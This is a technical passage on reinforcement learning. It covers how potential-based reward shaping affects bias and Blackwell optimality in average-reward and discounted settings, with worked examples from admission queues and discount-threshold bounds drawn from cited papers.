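A very good potential can remove the differences in bias. With Φ = h, the average-reward counterpart of using V*, an agent can reach the best gain by maximising only its next reward. In the queue with payment on entry, this potential takes the values 0, −4 and −10, and the expected shaped reward is 1 in every state under either limit. Both limits then have a bias of 0, so an agent comparing biases under the shaped rewards has no reason to prefer the larger limit.

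### General results for queues

The small queue illustrates a result about the M/M/1 queue, in which customers arrive at random at a constant average rate and a single server takes a random time to serve each one. Haviv and Puterman (1998), in *Bias Optimality in Controlled Queueing Systems*, considered a gatekeeper who receives a payment when each customer enters and pays holding costs that depend on the number present. They proved that the only gain-optimal stationary policies that satisfy the Bellman equation admit customers up to some limit. At most two such limits can tie, and they must be consecutive. The larger one gives the unique bias-optimal policy, which is also Blackwell-optimal. Their proof relies on the further condition for choosing among greedy policies.

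Haviv and Puterman also conjectured that the smaller limit would be bias-optimal if customers paid on completion. Lewis and Puterman (2000) confirmed this in *A note on bias optimality in controlled queueing systems*.

The bias-shift formula shows that moving the payment must favour the smaller limit, because that limit keeps fewer customers in the system on average. The formula does not show that the shift is always large enough to change which limit is bias-optimal, but for the step-by-step queue the relative values do.

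Let the payment be R and let holding costs rise with the number of customers. The room can be any size. Suppose that limits L and L + 1 tie for the highest gain. Raising the limit from L to L + 1 adds one state, with L + 1 customers. The system spends some of its time in that state and the rest in the other states, in the same proportions as before. The average relative value therefore rises if the new state's relative value is above the old average and falls if it is below.

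With payment on entry, a customer already in the system has paid and can only add costs, so relative values fall as the queue grows. The new state is therefore below the old average, and the larger limit has the higher bias. With payment on completion, each additional customer up to the limit is worth admitting, so relative values rise or stay level as the queue grows. States L and L + 1 have equal relative values because the two limits tie. If L is at least 1, at least one shorter queue has a lower relative value, because no other limit ties with these two. The new state is then above the old average, so the smaller limit has the higher bias.

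If L is 0, the manager chooses between an empty desk and one customer at a time. With payment on completion, the payment exactly covers the expected holding cost in every step, and the two limits have the same bias.

Hautphenne and Haviv (2015), in *The Bias Optimal K in the M/M/1/K Queue*, compared consecutive capacities with equal gain under several cost and reward structures. The better capacity again depended on whether customers brought the reward on arrival or on departure, and also on the number of customers at the start. In some cases, one capacity was better below a certain starting number and the other above it. In the small queue here, the starting number makes no difference. From zero, one or two customers, the larger limit leads by 8/3 with payment on entry and trails by 1/3 with payment on completion.

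### Whether bias should matter to a designer

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that gain-optimal policies are poorly suited to practice because a system's early behaviour does not affect the average. Mahadevan tested a bias-optimal learning method on an admission queue and reported that it used the queue much more efficiently than a gain-optimal method did.

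These are good reasons to care about start-up costs, but shaping cannot change how policies rank by bias if they all settle into the same routine. It can change the ranking only when their long-run average potentials differ, and in the queue it is less clear what the bias should mean to the manager.

For example, suppose that after a long time the manager stops admitting customers and serves those still in the room. Clearing the room costs 2 on average if one customer is present and 6 if two are. The expected cost is 1 with the smaller limit and 8/3 with the larger. If customers pay on entry, the manager finishes 2 − 1 = 1 ahead of the long-run income for that limit with the smaller limit, and 14/3 − 8/3 = 2 ahead with the larger. If customers pay on completion, the manager also collects an average of 3 from the remaining customers with the smaller limit and 6 with the larger, and again finishes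 1 and 2 ahead.

The larger limit is therefore better by 1 whichever way customers pay. Every run now ends with an empty room, where the potential is 0, so moving the payment cannot change the ranking. Bias is defined for a desk that never closes, so it leaves out the cost of clearing the room and any payments still due. A manager who expects to close one day should include these amounts in the comparison.

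When the potential is only a training aid, the shaping reward has no value outside training, so the correct bias is the one computed from the task reward.

The loss is often small. In the queue with payment on entry, the larger limit's advantage is less than three steps' income, or about 0.27% of the total after 1,000 steps. A potential with a large span can cause a larger loss, but still only once.

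Exact ties in gain may also be rare. If the payment is 5.9 instead of 6, the smaller limit has the higher gain by about 0.008 per step and is bias-optimal with or without shaping. With payment on entry, the larger limit still has the higher expected total for roughly the first 320 steps. A designer who plans to run the desk for 100 steps should compare totals over 100 steps, since gain and bias both compare policies over the long run. Exact ties are more common in deterministic tasks with round-number rewards, and they are unavoidable in tasks that end, where every policy has a gain of 0.

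Regret theory gives another reason not to worry about this change. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* uses the optimal bias to define the Bellman gap, which is the amount by which an action falls short in the Bellman equation. Shaping leaves these gaps unchanged whenever the relative values are unique up to a constant. In the queue, admitting and rejecting a second customer both have a gap of zero, so neither limit is better for a learner judged by these gaps.

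### How to restore the original ranking

The simplest repair is to use shaping only to find the gain-optimal policies and then compare their biases using the task reward alone. If the program recorded only shaped rewards, the designer can correct each policy's bias afterwards:

h^π(s) = h'^π(s) + Φ(s) − Φ̄^π(s).

For policies that start in the same state, it is enough to subtract each policy's long-run average potential from its bias. In the queue with payment on completion, these averages are −3 and −6, and subtracting them from the two biases gives 2 and 14/3, the values for payment on entry.

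Subtracting a constant from the potential cannot make this correction, because it leaves every policy's bias unchanged. The amount to subtract differs between policies, but a reward function must give the same reward for a transition whichever policy the agent follows.

A designer can build the correction into an algorithm that searches for bias-optimal policies. Yu and Heidt's method first estimates the optimal bias, using discounted values with the gain subtracted from each reward. It then uses the negative of this estimate as the reward in a second average-reward problem, restricted to actions that are close to greedy. If the first stage uses shaped rewards, the designer should add Φ to the bias estimate before the second stage. For the queue, adding −6 per customer to the values 0, 2 and 2 gives 0, −4 and −10, and the second stage again chooses the larger limit.

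This works when the relative values are unique up to a constant, as they are in the queue. Yu and Heidt point out that they are not always unique, even when the agent can travel between all states. For example, if two separate routines have the same gain and the agent can move between them only by losing reward, the Bellman equation may allow a range of differences between their relative values. Adding Φ back then gives a valid solution to the original equation, but not necessarily the one that corresponds to the optimal bias. Comparing each policy's corrected bias avoids this problem.

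Jiang and colleagues' training method also adds the potential back before it chooses an action. This recovers a gain-optimal policy, which was their only goal. The method has no second stage, so when several actions tie, it may choose any of them, just as it might without shaping.

Measuring bias by simulation requires care even without shaping, because the random variation in a long run can hide a small head start. In the queue with payment on entry, the total reward over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 50 with the smaller limit and 68 with the larger. The designer would need about 4,000 runs of each policy for the lead of 8/3 to reach twice its standard error. Short runs are more efficient here, since almost all of the head start appears within 20 steps. A system that takes longer to settle would need longer runs.

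## What happens as the discount approaches one

Designers often train with a discount of 0.99 or 0.999 when they want a high average reward. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give two reasons: discounted problems approximate average-reward problems accurately as the discount approaches 1, and they are simpler to analyze mathematically. Matched shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies at every discount below 1, but at 1 it becomes undiscounted shaping, which can change which policy is bias-optimal. The split of a discounted value into gain and bias explains this apparent paradox.

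### Gain and bias inside a discounted value

For a fixed policy π in a finite MDP,

V_γ^π(s) = ρ^π(s)/(1 − γ) + h^π(s) + e_γ(s),

where ρ is the gain, h is the bias and e_γ(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. To see where the terms come from, subtract the gain from every reward. The subtracted amounts, discounted and added up, come to ρ/(1 − γ). What is left is the discounted sum of r_t − ρ, and this approaches the bias. It does so even on a cycle where the running totals never settle, because slowly fading weights average over the cycle just as the definition of bias does.

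The courier's near trip is worth exactly 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 100 − 0.5025 = 99.4975. The gain of 1 and the bias of −0.5 together give 99.5, so the third term is only −0.0025.

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) treated the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the three-term formula to that paper in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021). They credit Veinott (1969) with using the full series, which replaces e_γ with a sum of powers of (1 − γ)/γ.

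The number of states must be finite. With infinitely many states, ranking policies by discounted totals near γ = 1 can disagree with ranking them by averaged running totals, as Flynn showed in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*.

### Blackwell optimality

The gain term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a higher gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias. Among policies with equal gain, those with higher bias are better, and later terms in the series break any remaining ties. A policy that is best under this ordering is Blackwell-optimal, meaning it is optimal for every return discount sufficiently close to 1.

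Every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) summarise the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies from a given state either are identical or cross finitely many times. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies and states, there is a last crossing below 1. A policy that is optimal at any discount between that crossing and 1 is optimal at all of them.

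Veinott defined a family of criteria, numbered from −1, that link gain optimality to Blackwell optimality. Criterion −1 is gain optimality, criterion 0 is bias optimality, and each later criterion accounts for one more term. In a task with n states, any policy that meets criterion n − 2 is also Blackwell-optimal, as Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) note in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*.

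Bias can fail to distinguish a Blackwell-optimal choice from one that is not. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step to take it, and the task then ends. Both choices have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1, but only taking the reward now is Blackwell-optimal, because the delayed reward is worth only γ.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this property to train language models to be as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate options, as brief as possible. If the discount is too low, the model will give up accuracy for brevity. Suppose one style of answer is right 90% of the time after 1,000 tokens and another is right 85% of the time after 500. At γ = 0.999, their discounted values are 0.33 and 0.52, and the more accurate style has the higher value only when γ is above about 0.99989.

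### Four ways for the shaping discount to behave

The multiplier in the mismatch identity, (β − γ)/(1 − γ), equals 1 − (1 − β)/(1 − γ). The shaped value is therefore

V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) + [1 − (1 − β)/(1 − γ)] · Φ̄_γ^π(s),

where Φ̄_γ is the discounted average of the potentials ahead. As γ approaches 1, this average approaches the long-run average potential Φ̄. With a fixed, bounded potential, the result depends on what β does in the meantime.

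| Shaping discount as γ → 1 | (1 − β)/(1 − γ) | Gain term | Bias term | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = γ | 1 | ρ | h − Φ(s) | All, at every γ |
| β = 1 | 0 | ρ | h − Φ(s) + Φ̄ | Gain, but not always bias |
| β fixed below 1 | Grows without limit | ρ − (1 − β)Φ̄ | Also shifts | None guaranteed |
| 1 − β = c(1 − γ) | c | ρ | h − Φ(s) + (1 − c)Φ̄ | Gain, but not always bias unless c = 1 |

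The first two rows resolve the paradox. As shown earlier, the difference between matched and undiscounted shaping shrinks at each step as γ rises, but its discounted total does not shrink and tends to Φ̄. The two bias terms differ by exactly this amount, which is lost if we take the limit of the shaping reward before summing the rewards. Matched shaping also preserves the Blackwell-optimal policies, although its reward function changes slightly with γ.

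The third row is the gain shift found earlier for average-reward agents, and the fourth covers discounts that approach 1 together. In the queue with payment on entry and a potential of −6 per customer, the larger limit's lead in bias becomes 8/3 − 3(1 − c), so the larger limit remains better when c is above 1/9. If 1 − β shrinks more slowly than 1 − γ, for instance as the square root of 1 − γ, the gain ranking is still preserved, but the potential outweighs the bias among policies with equal gain.

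The discounted total therefore depends on the ratio of 1 − β to 1 − γ, which is the training horizon divided by the shaping horizon, and not on the size of β − γ alone. With β = 0.909 and γ = 0.9, the discounts differ by 0.009, the horizons are about 11 and 10 steps, and the multiplier is 0.09. With β = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, the discounts also differ by 0.009, but the horizons are 1,000 and 100 steps and the multiplier is 0.9.

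The earlier two-loop task shows the same pattern. Loop a has a gain of 1, loop b has a gain of 0.9, and K is the potential of loop b. The table gives the values of K for which the agent wrongly chooses b.

| Shaping discount | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = γ | Never | Never | Never |
| β = 1 | K > 0.9 | K > 9.9 | K > 99.9 |
| β = 0.95 | K > 1.8 | K < −2.48 | K < −2.04 |
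| 1 − β = 2(1 − γ) | K < −0.9 | K < −9.9 | K < −99.9 |

With β = 1, shaping adds K to loop b at every γ, but loop a's unshaped lead grows from 0.9 to 9.9 to 99.9 as γ approaches one, so no fixed potential can keep loop b ahead. With β = 0.95, the threshold potential converges to −2, where shaping adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per step, which equals the difference in gain between the loops.

A higher discount does not protect the choice in this way when the loops have equal gains. If both loops gave a reward of 1 per step and loop a gave an extra 1 on entry, loop a would lead by 1 at every discount, and with β = 1 any K above 1 would reverse the choice. A higher discount also doesn't help if the potential grows with it. For example, if a faulty value estimate sets K to 0.2/(1 − γ), the agent chooses b at all three discounts.

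Undiscounted shaping can change the Blackwell-optimal policy even where it leaves gain and bias unchanged. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 one step later, and the waiting state has potential K while the other states have potential 0. With β = 1, waiting earns K − γK in shaping reward, so it is worth γ + (1 − γ)K. If K is above 1, this exceeds the value of taking the reward now, which is 1, for every γ below 1.

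### How close to 1 is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest discount above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. For the courier it is √(2/3), or about 0.816, the only discount at which the ranking of the near and far trips changes.

Grand-Clément and Petrik distinguish the Blackwell discount factor from the point beyond which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Other work had often confused the two. In their example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and two delayed options, worth 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² at discount γ. Taking 1 now is optimal for every discount from 1/2 upwards, but the last option ties with it at exactly 3/4. A program that solves the task at 3/4 might return that option, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4. They also build tasks with only two policies in which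 the best one switches as many times as desired as the discount changes. Finding the same optimal policy at 0.9 and 0.95 therefore does not guarantee that it will be optimal at 0.99.

The best general bounds come from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. Take a task with n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W in size, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. Every policy that is optimal at discount γ is Blackwell-optimal if

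γ/(1 − γ) > 4W · M^(n−1) · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the half brackets mean rounding down. The courier has n = 5, W = 5 and M = 1, so the right-hand side is 400 and any discount above 0.9975 is enough. With ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and probabilities in tenths, the right-hand side is about 1.8 trillion.

Much of that enormous number is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a task that shows why. With these values, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to try to pass nine gates in a row, each of which opens with probability 1/10. Failure sends it back to the start, and success gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Trying has the higher gain, but a discounting agent tries only if its discount is within about one billionth of 1.

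Deterministic tasks are much easier if only the gain matters. The required horizon then grows at most in proportion to Wn³, a result that Gaubert and colleagues credit to Zwick and Paterson. For Blackwell optimality, however, Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic tasks in which the required horizon grows faster than any fixed power of n.

An agent that only needs a nearly optimal gain can use a far lower discount. Suppose the best gain ρ* is the same from every state, and let h now be a solution of the average-reward Bellman equation. A policy that is greedy for h has a discounted value of ρ*/(1 − γ) + h(s) minus a discounted average of h over the states ahead, so its value is at least ρ*/(1 − γ) minus the span of h. The policy that is optimal at γ does at least as well from every state. Averaging its value over the states it visits in the long run, and multiplying by 1 − γ, gives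 its gain. Its gain therefore falls short of ρ* by at most

(1 − γ) × (span of h).

Mismatched shaping adds at most |β − γ| × (span of Φ) to this loss, by the earlier bound on discounted value. For the courier, h has a span of 3.75 and the two gains differ by 0.25, so the far trip is certain to be optimal when γ is above 0.933. With β = 1 and the usual potential, whose span is 3, this is guaranteed only when γ is above 0.963. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, gives a threshold for exact gain optimality and proves it is tight on an example. Gaubert and colleagues point out that his threshold also depends on the smallest difference in gain between policies, which a designer rarely knows before solving the task.

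### Using a high discount in place of average reward

A designer who uses a high discount as a substitute for average reward should still set β = γ. Setting β = 1 is right for a true average-reward agent, but with a discounted agent it can raise the discount needed to get the right answer. Without shaping, loop a is the better loop at every discount above 0. With β = 1 and K = 10, the agent chooses loop a only when the discount is above 0.9901, and with K = 100 only when it is above 0.999.

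Raising the training discount without updating the discount in the shaping code is worse. If both discounts start at 0.99 and the designer raises only γ to 0.999, the multiplier goes from 0 to −9, and the agent chooses loop b whenever K is below −11.1. Raising γ further should bring the agent closer to the best average reward, but it moves that threshold towards −10, so the agent chooses loop b for more values of K.

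Matching the discounts removes the distortion from shaping, but the agent still needs a discount high enough for the unshaped task, and high discounts make the task slower to solve. Allamigeon and colleagues cite guarantees in which the number of iterations grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ) when the task is known, and like 1/(1 − γ)³ for some methods that learn from experience. Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the number of iterations in these guarantees by about 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

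Numerical precision also limits how close to 1 the discount can usefully be. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes a two-state task in which all policies have the same gain and discounting picks out the best one only when the discount is above 10/11. But a discount too close to 1 makes the policies hard to tell apart, because the shared gain term dominates the computed values. For the courier at γ = 0.999, the value at the depot is about 1,248, while the optimal values of any two states differ by less than 4.

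In *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, Naik (2024) found that subtracting the average reward from each reward significantly improves standard discounted algorithms. The subtraction removes the large gain term and leaves the smaller differences the agent has to learn. Subtracting a fixed constant is harmless in an endless task.

The alternative is to train for average reward directly, with β = 1. Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, compared R-learning with discounted Q-learning in two test domains. With careful tuning, R-learning did better in both, but it was sensitive to how the agent explored and could get stuck repeating a suboptimal cycle.
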